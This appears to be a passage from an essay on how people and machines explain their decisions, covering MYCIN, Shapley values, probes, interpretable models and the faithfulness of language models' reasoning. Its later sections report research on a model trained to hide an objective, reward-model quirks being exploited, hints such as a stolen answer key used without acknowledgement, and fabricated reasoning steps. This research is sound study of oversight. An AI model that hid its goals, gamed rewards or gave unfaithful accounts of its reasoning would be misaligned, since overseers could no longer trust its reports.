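People seem to report their premises fairly well when they are asked promptly, as Ericsson and Simon advised, and when the question fits how they made the decision. Lagnado's subjects could say which clues they had used, and most of the flight instructors could describe their policies. People are also usually right about an influence that everyone would expect, such as the effect of a good academic record on how intelligent someone seems, but their reports then add little to what an outsider could guess.

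People are worse at saying how much each premise counted. They claim to have used more information than they did and to have weighted it more evenly, perhaps because considering everything sounds responsible. If an official lists eight factors in a decision, it is reasonable to suspect that two or three of them largely determined it.

Influences that don't look like reasons are the hardest to report. In experiments by Bibb Latané and John Darley, people were less likely to help someone in distress when others were present, yet they kept denying that the others had affected them, however the researchers put the question. People also have trouble reporting the influence of the order of items in a display or a word they recently memorised. Many such influences affect which premises come to mind, or how much the person searches before deciding. They are not premises themselves, because the person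 never took anything as given about them. An explanation can therefore include the right premises and still omit why the person reasoned from those and not others.

The photographs show a different kind of failure. Dark hair is a good reason for liking a face, but the person came up with it after the choice, from what was in front of her. This risk is greatest when a choice was quick and mattered little, and when the person can look at the thing chosen to find reasons. A head teacher who keeps notes on each applicant is less likely to make this mistake than one who looks at the successful applicant and tries to remember what she liked.

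An assessor who takes notes can still misjudge how much weight she gives each criterion, but a record of her ratings can help her avoid this. If she tells applicant C that she cares equally about teaching and academic record, he can point out that applicant B had the same two marks the other way round, yet she gave B 70 and him 54.

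## Inspecting machines with written rules and with learned weights

A computer program can keep a fuller record than the head teacher's because it can store every rule it applies and every result. MYCIN, which Stanford researchers built in the 1970s, kept such a record. It advised doctors on which bacteria were probably causing an infection and which drugs to give. Its developers drew several hundred if-then rules from medical experts, and a doctor could question the program about them by typing WHY or HOW.

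### Reading back the rules

MYCIN worked backwards from a goal. To identify an organism, it looked up the rules that could settle the question and checked their conditions one by one. If a condition was still unknown, determining whether it was true became a new goal, and MYCIN tried other rules or prompted the doctor for the answer.

Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, reproduce part of a consultation in which MYCIN asked whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital. The doctor typed WHY. The program replied that the answer would help it find the organism's category. It had already established that the organism was rod-shaped, was gram-negative (the result of a staining test) and could grow with or without oxygen. If, in addition, the patient had caught the infection outside hospital, Rule 037 gave strong evidence (0.8 on a scale that ends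 at 1) that the organism belonged to the family Enterobacteriaceae. When the doctor typed WHY again, the program gave its next goal, which was to identify the organism, and the rule that used the category to do so.

The HOW command worked in the other direction. When the doctor asked how MYCIN had concluded that the organism could grow with or without oxygen, it cited Rule 027. When he asked where it had got the result of the staining test, it displayed "You said so" and the number of the question he had answered.

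These answers were faithful because the program took them from a record it made as it ran. The record listed each goal, the rules it had tried and the condition at which a rule had failed. If MYCIN had run the permit office, the record would show that the application failed on its date, before the program got to the signature. An observer could not learn this from the clerk's decisions alone.

### What the rules left out

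William Clancey worked on MYCIN's explanations and later tried to use its rules to teach medical students. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article, he describes his surprise at how little the explanations helped a student. One rule says not to prescribe tetracycline, an antibiotic, to a child under eight. A student who asked about a six-year-old could learn that the child was under eight, but the rule doesn't record that the drug builds up in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth.

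A doctor who knows about the teeth also knows when to break the rule. She may prescribe the drug anyway if the infection might kill the child, an exception MYCIN could not derive.

Clancey found that doctors often couldn't justify the rules they followed either, or did so slowly and tentatively. He concluded that they didn't consciously go through the reasons when they applied a rule. The risk to the teeth therefore explains why medicine has this rule, but it may not have been an operative premise when a particular doctor withheld the drug, and it was certainly not one when MYCIN did. We can explain MYCIN's decision by citing the child's age, but the student is dissatisfied because he also wants to understand the rule.

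The strategy behind the rules was also hidden. One rule links alcoholism to certain kinds of meningitis, but it first requires the patient to be over 17. The age condition only stops the program from asking whether a child drinks, though a student could easily take it for medical evidence. In another consultation, MYCIN asked whether the patient lived in crowded conditions before it asked about alcohol. It did so because it tried its rules in numerical order, the order in which people had entered them. A doctor who asked the questions in that order might have had a medical reason, such as considering common causes first.

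Clancey and a colleague reorganised the rules in a new program, NEOMYCIN, and stated its strategy separately from its medical facts. They needed many hours with the original authors to work out what each condition was for. Years later, Clancey recalled labelling his printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows". By then he thought a better label would be "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know".

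### A program that kept its reasons

According to *XPLAIN* (Swartout, 1983), programs like MYCIN can't justify their behavior because they run without some of the knowledge their programmers needed to write them. The paper compares this to people baking a cake from a recipe without knowing what the baking powder does.

William Swartout worked on a program that advised doctors about digitalis, a heart drug whose effective dose is close to a poisonous one. When a doctor asked why the original program asked for the blood calcium level, the program's explanation was that it was checking for sensitivity due to calcium, as a step towards beginning therapy. This is true, but a doctor could have guessed it from the question.

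Swartout's solution was XPLAIN, a system that wrote the advice program itself and recorded how it did so. It drew on two stores of knowledge:

- **Facts about the heart.** Low potassium, high calcium and too much digitalis can each lead to the same dangerous rhythm.
- **Principles of treatment.** If a drug and some other condition can cause the same dangerous change, give less of the drug to patients who have the condition.

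XPLAIN searched the facts for conditions that fitted the principle. It found low potassium and high calcium, and wrote a check for each into the program. In a sample consultation in Swartout's *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (1981), the doctor asks why the program needs the potassium level. The answer is that low potassium can disturb the heart's rhythm as digitalis does, so the program will reduce the dose if the level is low.

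This answer explains why the program contains the check. The finished program did not reason about heart rhythms when it advised on a patient, because XPLAIN had already done that reasoning. The original program multiplied the dose by 0.75 for a patient with high calcium. The facts about heart rhythms justify a multiplier below 1, but not 0.75 specifically.

### One refusal and two ways to explain it

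Developers of a program that learns from examples run a training procedure that adjusts large sets of numbers, called weights, until the program's outputs fit the examples. Nobody writes the program's rules. Suppose a bank trains a model on its past loans, and the model learns to approve anyone who earns at least 30,000 or has at least 10,000 in savings. Nobody at the bank knows this. The model refuses a loan to a gardener who earns 24,000 and has saved 4,000.

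Feature attribution divides the responsibility for a decision among the model's inputs. One popular method uses Shapley values, which game theorists use to divide a team's winnings among its players. To apply it here, we can compare the gardener with a dentist who earns 40,000 and has saved 20,000, and whom the model approved. We replace the dentist's figures with the gardener's one at a time, counting an approval as 1 and a refusal as 0.

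| Order of replacement | Change due to income | Change due to savings |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0 | −1 |
| Savings first | −1 | 0 |
| Average | −½ | −½ |

If we replace the income first, nothing changes, because the dentist's savings are enough for approval. Replacing the savings then produces the refusal. If we replace the savings first, the refusal comes only when we replace the income, so on average each input accounts for half the change. With more inputs, the Shapley value of input j is the average of v(S and j) − v(S) over every order of replacement, where S is the set of inputs already replaced and v is the model's output.

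*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) gives the mathematical case for this method, which is that it is the only one with all four of these properties. The shares add up to the whole difference, inputs that play the same part get equal shares, an input that never changes the output gets a share of zero, and when two models are added together, each input's share is the sum of its shares in the separate models.

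A counterfactual explanation instead describes the nearest cases in which the decision would have been different. The gardener would have got her loan with an income of 30,000 or savings of 10,000. This is more useful to her, because she knows that she could save another 6,000 and apply again.

Neither explanation shows what rule the model uses. Suppose a second model adds income to savings and approves anyone whose total is at least 34,000. The gardener's total is 28,000, so this model also refuses her, and she would again need another 6,000 of either. If we replace one of the dentist's figures with hers, the total is still 44,000, so income and savings again get half the blame each. So the two models have the same Shapley values and the same counterfactuals for her case, but only the second would approve a neighbour who earns 27,000 and has saved 8,000.

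Shapley values don't show whether a model requires either of two conditions or both. If a third model required both enough income and enough savings, each would also get half the blame, although the gardener would now have to improve both. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) quotes the complaint that there is no standard way to turn Shapley values into a statement about what a model does, so developers rely on their own interpretation of the numbers. It proposes reporting directly which factors are necessary or sufficient for a decision.

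*Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) uses counterfactuals to check feature attributions. On a set of loan data, the attribution method LIME gave the loan's grade the highest score in 98 per cent of cases, and another, SHAP, did so in 73 per cent. The researchers then tried to reverse decisions by changing only one input. Inputs with higher scores were generally more necessary to the decision. But single-input reversals became much harder to find when the researchers asked for several different ones per case.

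Counterfactuals can also include irrelevant changes. A careless search might reverse the gardener's refusal by raising her savings and changing her telephone number. Some methods score an input by how often it changes in such searches. *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) warns that these scores may not distinguish the inputs a model uses from those that only changed during the search.

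### Choosing the comparison

We chose the dentist for convenience, and the result depends on that choice. If we instead compare the gardener with a pensioner who has an income of 18,000 and savings of 50,000, savings get all of the blame. Income gets none, because the pensioner's income was too low as well. Both results are correct. The first explains why the model refused the gardener but approved the dentist, and the second explains why it refused her but approved the pensioner.

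Researchers usually compare the model's output for a case with its average output. They then estimate what the model would output given only some of the applicant's figures, which requires filling in the rest. Of the two common methods, the marginal method draws the missing figures from all applicants, while the conditional method draws them only from applicants who share the known figures.

Suppose a model uses only savings to decide. Half the bank's applicants have high incomes and high savings, and the other half have low incomes and low savings. The model approves half of all applicants, so when it refuses someone, there is −0.5 to divide between income and savings. The marginal method assigns all of this to savings. The conditional method assigns −0.25 to income, although the model never uses it, because we can predict from an applicant's low income that the model will refuse him.

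Recent papers disagree about whether the conditional or the marginal method is standard. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) reports that SHAP was originally defined as conditional, but that the most widely used software is marginal. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional version standard. The marginal method seems better for finding operative premises, since it attributes nothing to an input that the model ignores. But it requires running the model on descriptions of people who don't exist, such as applicants with low incomes and high savings. Researchers who invent patients to test a doctor's judgement also risk creating unrealistic cases.

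### Reading and changing internal states

The bank could discover its model's rule by trying many combinations of income and savings. But a model with 20 inputs, each with ten levels, would have 10²⁰ combinations, too many to try. Even a complete table of inputs and decisions would not show how the model reached those decisions, so researchers also study a network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output.

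A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict some fact from these activations. Suppose a probe on the bank's network can tell with 99 per cent accuracy whether an applicant owns a car. The network then carries information about car ownership, but it may not use that information. Car owners may just tend to earn more, so the probe can infer car ownership from what the network computes about income.

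To test whether information about cars influenced the decision, a researcher can change the network's activations for the gardener until the probe reads "owns a car", then let the network finish its computation. If it still refuses the loan, that information probably had little influence, unless the network also stores it somewhere else that she missed. If it approves the loan, she has to check that she didn't also change what the network had computed about income.

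The common-cause criterion for a learned premise requires the same state to help produce all the responses that the premise bears on, so one successful intervention isn't enough to meet it. In an early attempt to edit a language model, Meng and colleagues (2022) altered its weights so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome (*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*). *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen and colleagues, 2023) found that after edits of this kind, models often failed to change their answers to related questions. We would expect this if each edit had changed one memorised sentence.

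Lindsey, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) came closer to meeting the criterion in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They had Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku complete a sentence about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The model answered "Austin", and the researchers found activity that seemed to represent Texas as an intermediate step. When they replaced it with activity for California, the model answered "Sacramento". They also asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Some of the same internal features were active in all three languages, and replacing the features for "opposite" with those for "synonym" changed the answer to a synonym in each.

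This is good evidence that one state helps produce several responses. But the researchers also found a more direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the premise that Dallas is in Texas was only part of what produced the answer. They reported that their method gave a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The method also relies on a second, more readable model that they trained to imitate parts of the first, which it does imperfectly.

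Other researchers doubt that networks actually compute with such features. A Google DeepMind team reported in 2025 that features from sparse autoencoders, a popular method, were less useful than a simple probe for recognising harmful requests, and decided to put less effort into the method. The result weakens the case that networks use these features but doesn't disprove it, since a feature could influence answers and still be a poor detector of harm.

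Two further papers from 2025 raise a more basic problem, which is that many different explanations can fit the same network. Méloux and colleagues, in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained small networks on simple logical tasks and then searched for every explanation of certain standard kinds. They found many different circuits that reproduced a network's behaviour, and several different algorithms that fitted its internal states. Sutter and colleagues, in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, argued that a researcher can match almost any network to any algorithm if the translation from activations to concepts can be arbitrarily complicated. They obtained a perfect match, as measured by interventions, even with untrained language models that could not do the task.

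So an intervention that works is strong evidence only if the researcher used a fairly simple translation and did not adjust it to fit the result. The Dallas experiment meets this standard reasonably well, because the activity for California came from a different prompt and led to the right capital. We would have more reason to say the model held a premise about Texas if the same replacement also changed its answers about the state's governor and largest city.

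### Models simple enough to read

Cynthia Rudin, an American computer scientist, thinks courts and banks should avoid these difficulties by using models that people can read. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models* (2019), she argues that a simplified explanation of a complex model must sometimes be wrong. If it agreed with the model in every case, we could throw the model away and use the explanation. A defendant given an explanation that agrees with the model in 90 per cent of cases can't tell whether his case is in the other 10 per cent.

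One of her examples is a rule for predicting whether someone will be rearrested within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Florida, the rule was about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial tool that can use more than a hundred facts about a person.

A defendant could check such a rule against his own record in a minute. He would know the premises and procedure that led to the prediction, which attributions and probes cannot guarantee. He would still have Clancey's problem, because the rule does not include the reason the age limit for men is 20. Rudin's proposal also works best when the inputs already mean something to people, as ages and offences do, and nobody has written a short list of readable rules that can hold a conversation.

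*Human and Artificial Decision Making* (Katsikopoulos, 2024) reaches a similar position from Simon's work. It proposes simple heuristics as common ground between people and machines, because people decide using a few pieces of information and some machine learning methods look for models that use only a few. In 64 classification tasks, two kinds of simple heuristic came on average within half a percentage point of a standard method for growing larger decision trees. The larger trees did better on easy tasks and the heuristics on hard ones.

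His most striking case concerns military checkpoints in Afghanistan between 2004 and 2009, where soldiers had to judge whether an approaching car was hostile. In 1,020 of 1,053 incidents involving civilians, they seem to have relied on whether the driver obeyed instructions. These incidents left 204 civilians injured or dead. Researchers consulted military experts and added a few more yes-or-no questions to form a short decision tree. Applied to the same records, the tree would have reduced the number of injured or dead civilians to an estimated 78. The estimate was made in hindsight, and the records contain only seven suicide attacks, too few to show reliably how many attackers the tree would miss.

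A computer that runs a simple decision tree uses that tree to decide, because the tree is its procedure. A simple tree also fitted the decisions of London magistrates, but it was still uncertain whether they had used it.

Simple rules can also leave the difficult part to someone's judgement. Katsikopoulos praises the historian Allan Lichtman's 13 true-or-false "keys" for predicting American presidential elections. Lichtman predicts that the party in power will lose if six or more keys are false. One key is that the party's candidate is charismatic or a national hero. Anyone can read that premise, but whoever decides whether a candidate is charismatic relies on learned premises that the list doesn't contain. Lichtman's keys failed in 2024, when he predicted that Kamala Harris would win.

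### Explaining machines as we explain people

The philosopher John Zerilli argues in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* (2022) that Rudin asks for too much. When a council bans tall buildings, we accept the explanation that it wanted to protect the area's parks and believed the ban would do so, without examining its members' brains. Zerilli argues that we should usually accept the same sort of explanation when a machine takes over a person's job. In his view, an explanation is often good enough to assess a decision if it is short, gives something like beliefs and aims, and lets us predict what the system will do.

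His best example is a program that distinguished wolves from huskies. LIME, an attribution method, showed that the program was relying on snow in the background. Once we describe this as a belief that snow means a wolf, we know enough to reject the program's reason without knowing how millions of weights produced it.

Zerilli does not require the explanation to describe how the system actually works. He considers a model that predicts reoffending from age and criminal record, both of which are correlated with race in most data. An explanation that cited race would be somewhat misleading, but he thinks it would still be valuable if it predicted the scores. It would not be a faithful explanation, because race was not among the model's inputs. It could help someone challenge the effects of the scores, but it would not identify an input for a developer to remove.

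It is also easier to claim that a machine's outputs can be predicted than to show it. Zerilli writes that researchers found they could predict the output of a risk tool with 137 variables from a person's age and number of previous convictions. The study he cites, by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid (2018), found that those two facts predicted reoffending about as well as the tool did. This doesn't show that the two facts explain the tool, because two equally accurate methods can still give many people different scores.

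Zerilli accepts that we sometimes need to know more. A system might rate pneumonia patients with asthma as low risk because they recover unusually well. We can state that reason, but we can't judge it until we learn that hospitals treat these patients more aggressively. Sending them home because of the low rating would deprive them of the treatment that causes their recovery. Engineers also need to look inside a system to repair it.

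This argument relies on the charge that critics hold machines to a double standard, because courts accept a judge's stated reasons even though her brain is at least as hard to read as a neural network. The charge is partly fair against anyone who demands a complete account of a network's weights. But people's stated reasons are often incomplete or wrong, as the experiments with stockings and photographs showed, so equal treatment might only mean accepting the same errors from machines that we already accept from people.

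There are also practical reasons to ask more of machines. One model may decide a million applications, so a mistaken premise can do far more damage in a model than in one loan officer. A machine is also much easier to examine. The bank can copy its model and run the gardener's application again with different savings, but it can't restore a loan officer to his state before he read the form and then show him the form with one number changed.

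Zerilli also argues that we can trust explanations of machines because the systems he discusses are too simple to deceive anyone. That is reasonable for a program that sorts pictures of dogs, but it is no longer safe to assume of language models. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein, Bricken and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to pursue an aim that it would not admit to when questioned. They then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine its weights and training data succeeded, and the team that could only question it did not.

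### Principles that training is meant to teach

Some companies now write down principles, then train a model to follow them. Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in 2023 and replaced it with a much longer one in January 2026. In the newer text, Anthropic absolutely prohibits a few things, such as helping to make weapons that could kill large numbers of people, but mostly explains its reasons and asks for good judgement. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, first published its Model Spec in 2024. The document includes rules for whose instructions take priority when OpenAI, a software developer and a user want different things.

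Developers can use such a text in training in several ways. In a method Anthropic described in 2022, a model writes an answer, criticises it using one of the principles and rewrites it. The developers train the model on the rewritten answers. The model then compares pairs of answers using the principles, and further training rewards it for producing the kind of answer these comparisons favour. In a method OpenAI described in 2024, the developers train a model to recall the relevant rules and reason from them before it answers.

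Suppose a user shows Claude a dull poem he has written for his wife's birthday and asks whether it is good. Claude kindly says that it needs more work. This answer fits the constitution, which rules out even white lies, but the constitution may not be what explains it.

Anthropic's staff took the constitution as given when they decided which answers to reward, so it was a premise of their decisions and helps to explain them. In this respect it resembles the principles that XPLAIN used to write its program. But XPLAIN recorded how it derived each step from a principle, so a doctor could trace any check back to its reason. Training changes billions of weights a little at a time and leaves no record that connects a sentence of the constitution with a particular answer.

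Claude could also have given the same answer for other reasons. It learned from human writing, including the work of honest critics, and people who rate answers may prefer useful criticism to flattery. Kaufman's forest rangers present the same difficulty, since their manual and their training supported the same decisions.

Marks and colleagues found experimental evidence that a written text can teach a model something general. They trained a model on invented documents about supposed quirks of the systems that score its answers during training. One document claimed that these systems prefer recipes with chocolate in them, even when chocolate doesn't belong. The researchers then rewarded the model for exploiting some of the quirks, and it went on to exploit others that it had only read about. It is unlikely to have learned these habits from ordinary writing, so the documents are the likely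 explanation. But because the researchers designed the training to produce this effect, the result doesn't show how much the constitution shapes Claude's behaviour.

Written principles may also fail to settle what a model should do. For *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight, Peng and colleagues (2025) wrote more than 300,000 requests that set one value against another and gave them to 12 models from four companies. The models' answers differed substantially in more than 70,000 cases. OpenAI's models were much more likely to break the Model Spec on requests where they disagreed strongly with each other. If two models had the same written principles but gave different answers, the principles alone can't explain why either model answered as it did.

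A company could test the influence of its text more directly by training two copies of a model in the same way, except that one copy's constitution allows white lies. If only that copy praised the dull poem, the difference in the text would have caused the difference in the answers. The developers would still have to find out what the stricter copy had learned. It might avoid all white lies, or it might only avoid praising bad writing and still tell a user that it loved an ugly jumper he had knitted.

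## Testing the reasons language models give

The developers could ask the model why it told the user that it loved the jumper. A language model will answer fluently, as the passers-by did when they explained their choice of stockings, but its answer may have as little to do with the actual reason as theirs did. But researchers can train a preference into a model and then ask about it, which they can't do with a passer-by. They can also repeat a question with one line changed, as the bank could with the gardener's application.

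### Asking a model for its weights

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini preferences that nobody could guess. They set up 100 characters, each with one kind of decision to make. Macbeth chose between condos, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. The options differed in five attributes, and each character had a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute. The character multiplied each attribute by its weight, added up the results and took the option with the higher total.

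Suppose Macbeth gives natural light a weight of 80 and ceiling height a weight of −40. This example leaves out the other three attributes. One condo scores 0.9 for light and 0.8 for height, which gives (80 × 0.9) − (40 × 0.8) = 40. Another scores 0.5 and 0.1, which gives (80 × 0.5) − (40 × 0.1) = 36. Macbeth chooses the first condo, although he dislikes its high ceilings.

The researchers trained both models on 50 choices by each character, 5,000 in all, without showing them the weights. They then had each model make 50 new choices per character and fitted weights to those choices. This is policy capturing with a model in place of the head teacher. The fitted weights correlated with the original random weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the models had learned the preferences fairly well.

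Next, the researchers asked each model to imagine making a choice for a character such as Macbeth and to say only how heavily it was weighting each attribute. The model answered ten times per character, and the researchers averaged the answers. Each answer came from a new conversation so that the model couldn't work out the weights from its earlier choices. The table shows how well the stated weights correlated with the fitted ones.

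| Whose stated weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, which never saw the choices | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Model trained on the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same model after training in reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| New characters, before training in reporting | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| New characters, after training in reporting | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The original models can serve as the outsiders in Nisbett and Wilson's comparison. Their guesses about the weights were almost useless because the weights were random, so the trained models must have drawn on something they learned from the choices. The trained models' reports were still rough, since a correlation of 0.54 means the stated weights account for only about 29 per cent of the variation in the fitted ones.

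To train the models to report the weights, the researchers gave them the right weights for half the characters and tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves. They used the original random weights as the right answers, not the fitted ones. Where a model had failed to learn a random weight, its decisions probably still reflected some common sense, such as that most people want a bigger condo. Training it to report the fitted weights might therefore have taught it to answer from common sense.

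The models had not been trained on preferences for the new characters, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal, so they relied on their own ideas of what each one would like. Training the models to report their weights helped here too. But an outsider might guess some of these weights, so this is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than the results with random weights.

Plunkett and colleagues mention that the highest correlation anyone has found for people is about 0.80, close to the models' figure after training and far above the stockbrokers' 0.34. But they don't claim that the models introspect. Training on Macbeth's choices may have given a model two separate dispositions, one to avoid high ceilings and another to say that it avoids them. The choice and the report would then not come from a single premise, as the common-cause criterion requires. A researcher could check by altering the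 internal state that makes the model avoid high ceilings and seeing whether its report changes too.

Hoffman's warning about weighted sums also applies. A weighted sum produced the training examples, but the network may have learned another way to make nearly the same choices.

### A hint in the question

Plunkett's models had to answer a direct question about five named attributes. But someone who wants to know why a model gave an answer usually has to rely on what the model happens to mention. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they give a final answer. This text, called a chain of thought, looks like a record of how the model reached its answer.

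In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested how much this text leaves out by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. If a model answers C to the plain question but B when a hint points to B, the hint probably changed its answer, and the researchers can check whether the reasoning acknowledges it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that, in their tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25 per cent of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent.

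This design tells us more about individual cases than the stocking study, which could only compare groups. But a model that is about equally likely to answer B or C might switch after any small change in the question. Young used settings meant to make a model's answers repeatable, but asked each plain question only once.

Young repeated the experiment with 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions and six hints. For each question, all six hints pointed to the same wrong answer. Five of the hints added text, as the table shows.

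| Hint | What it told the model | Answers changed | Acknowledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | It had chosen this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| Expert opinion | A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Metadata | A tag attached to the question gives this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| Grader | The automatic marking system expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
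| Stolen key | Somebody got this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The sixth hint, which moved the wrong answer to the top of the list, changed only 186 answers, and Young left it out of this comparison. Across the other five, the models acknowledged the hint in 7,161 of 10,276 cases, or about 70 per cent. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and was only weakly related to model size.

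DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8 per cent of the hints that changed its answers, almost twice the rate Chen's team found. Young suggests that the newer hints were more explicit, DeepSeek may have updated the model, and the newer study used a broader definition of acknowledgement. So neither figure is a general measure of how faithful the model's reasoning is.

The measured rate of acknowledgement also depends on the method of judging. For Young's main results, another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint to reach its answer. A second method, which began with a search for key phrases, gave an overall rate of 82.6 per cent. The results differed most for the hint that gave a professor's opinion, at 53.9 per cent with the judge and 97.3 per cent with the second method. A model might write that a Stanford professor favours B, then argue for B on chemical grounds.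 A search for key phrases would count this as an acknowledgement, even though the model didn't give the professor's opinion as the reason for its answer.

People who see only the final answer learn much less. By a rougher keyword count, the models mentioned the hint in about 87.5 per cent of their reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, a model from OpenAI, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young thinks the models suppress what they have recognised. A simpler explanation is that the final answer to a multiple-choice question may be only a line or two long, so it leaves out most of the reasoning, including the hint.

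Whether a model mentions a hint may depend on how it assesses the hint. Young reports that Cornish and Rogers gave DeepSeek-R1 445 logic puzzles and found that it acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. Perhaps it mentions hints mainly when it finds fault with them. Chen's team also found that when training led models to exploit hints more often for reward, the models still mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

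*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning on standard test questions, so the problem isn't limited to questions with artificial, planted hints. One sign is that a model contradicts itself across two questions. For example, it might say yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when asked whether it is shorter, with a different argument each time. Something that neither argument mentions seems to incline the model towards yes. Models trained to write out their reasoning did better than others, but they weren't entirely faithful.

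### How a model added 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the sum of 36 and 59, and it answered 95. They then compared the model's explanation of its answer with a trace of its computation.

The trace showed two parallel calculations. One estimated that the sum was near 92. The other dealt only with the last digits and used something like a memorised table, in which 6 and 9 give a number ending in 5. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

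When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, its reply was that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. They traced the answer again within this conversation and found the same two calculations as before.

The model's explanation is a good justification, since carrying the 1 does give 95, but it is not faithful. Lindsey and colleagues think this is because the model learned to add and to explain addition in different ways. It learned to explain addition by imitating people's written explanations, and it learned to add as training adjusted its weights towards correct answers, so nothing forced its explanations to match how it adds. Plunkett used training in reporting to try to make a model's explanations match its actual process, at least for preferences.

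A child who gives the same explanation is probably right, because her teacher taught her to carry. The model, much like Nisbett and Wilson's subjects, gave the explanation people would find plausible, but it had learned a method people don't normally use.

This example is a single sum, and the researchers chose to report cases in which their tracing had worked. The model also gave its explanation after answering, so the example doesn't show that reasoning written before an answer is unfaithful. In another case, though, they found a model working backwards from a target answer, making up an intermediate value that would lead to it. A reader would have mistaken that value for a premise of the answer.

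### What a model can put into words

A model may leave out a premise that it could have stated, or one that it could not. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which tries to identify the internal states that a model can report. For each word in the model's vocabulary, they calculated which change in the model's activations would make it more likely to produce that word, immediately or later. They averaged the result over a thousand texts to find states that prepare the model to use the word in general, not just in one sentence. They could then list the words that a model was ready to use, and swap one for another.

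In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to complete a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" appeared in neither the sentence nor the answer, but it was among the words the model was ready to use. When the researchers swapped it for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. The model had therefore relied on a premise that it never stated but could have put into words.

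They also asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and then name it. They split the model's representation of each sport into the part linked to words and everything else. The part linked to words accounted for only 6 or 7 per cent of the representation's variance. Across all the categories they tested, replacing that part with the matching part for another item put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials. Replacing the rest did so in only 5 per cent.

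The model could also use information without involving the reportable part. To continue a passage with lines of a fixed width, it has to track the length of each line. While it did this, no numbers appeared among the words it was ready to use, and replacing numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties did not move the line breaks. When the researchers asked about the line width in one passage, the model answered 46. Numbers now appeared among those words, and the same replacement changed the answer to 65. The results were similar across 11 passages.

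The model can correctly report the width of a line, and the width does influence where it breaks the line. But the state that produces the report appears only when someone asks, so it is not the state that guides the line breaks. An accurate answer about a premise therefore doesn't show that the model had the premise in reportable form when it made the decision.

A model may also have a reportable state that doesn't influence what it does next, like the information about car ownership in the bank's network. When the model read a passage in Spanish, "Spanish" was among the words it was ready to use. After the researchers swapped that word for "French", the model identified the passage as French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in French. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

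Gurnee and colleagues warn that their method is incomplete. It identifies only states that correspond to a single item in the model's vocabulary, usually a word or part of one, so it could miss a premise such as "this customer is about to cancel".

### Reasoning that the answer depends on

Some researchers think the experiments with hints and sums give too pessimistic a picture of written reasoning. A model can copy a professor's answer or add two small numbers without writing down any working, so it doesn't have to mention doing so. On a harder problem, it may need to write down intermediate results to reach the answer. Similarly, a girl multiplying two three-digit numbers on paper uses her working to get the product, and she may be unable to finish if someone rubs out a line.

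A 2025 post by Von Arx, Deng and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, is titled "CoT may be highly informative despite 'unfaithfulness'" (cited in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, 2026). CoT is short for chain of thought. Young describes a similar argument, that a monitor can use this text even if it doesn't mirror everything the model computes, as long as it reliably shows signs of the behaviour the monitor is looking for.

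There is some indirect evidence that a model can need its written steps to solve a problem. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the words that Sonnet 4.5 was most ready to use, its performance on school mathematics problems fell much less if it could write out its steps than if it had to answer at once. They concluded that the model was using the written steps to store results it would otherwise have had to hold internally.

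An experimenter can also test the reasoning steps by changing them. Young describes experiments in which Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' reasoning short or put mistakes into it, then checked whether the answers changed. If a model gives the same answer after someone corrupts a step, it probably didn't rely on that step. The answers depended on the reasoning much more in some tasks than in others, so a monitor can't assume that a model needed a long chain of thought just because it wrote one.

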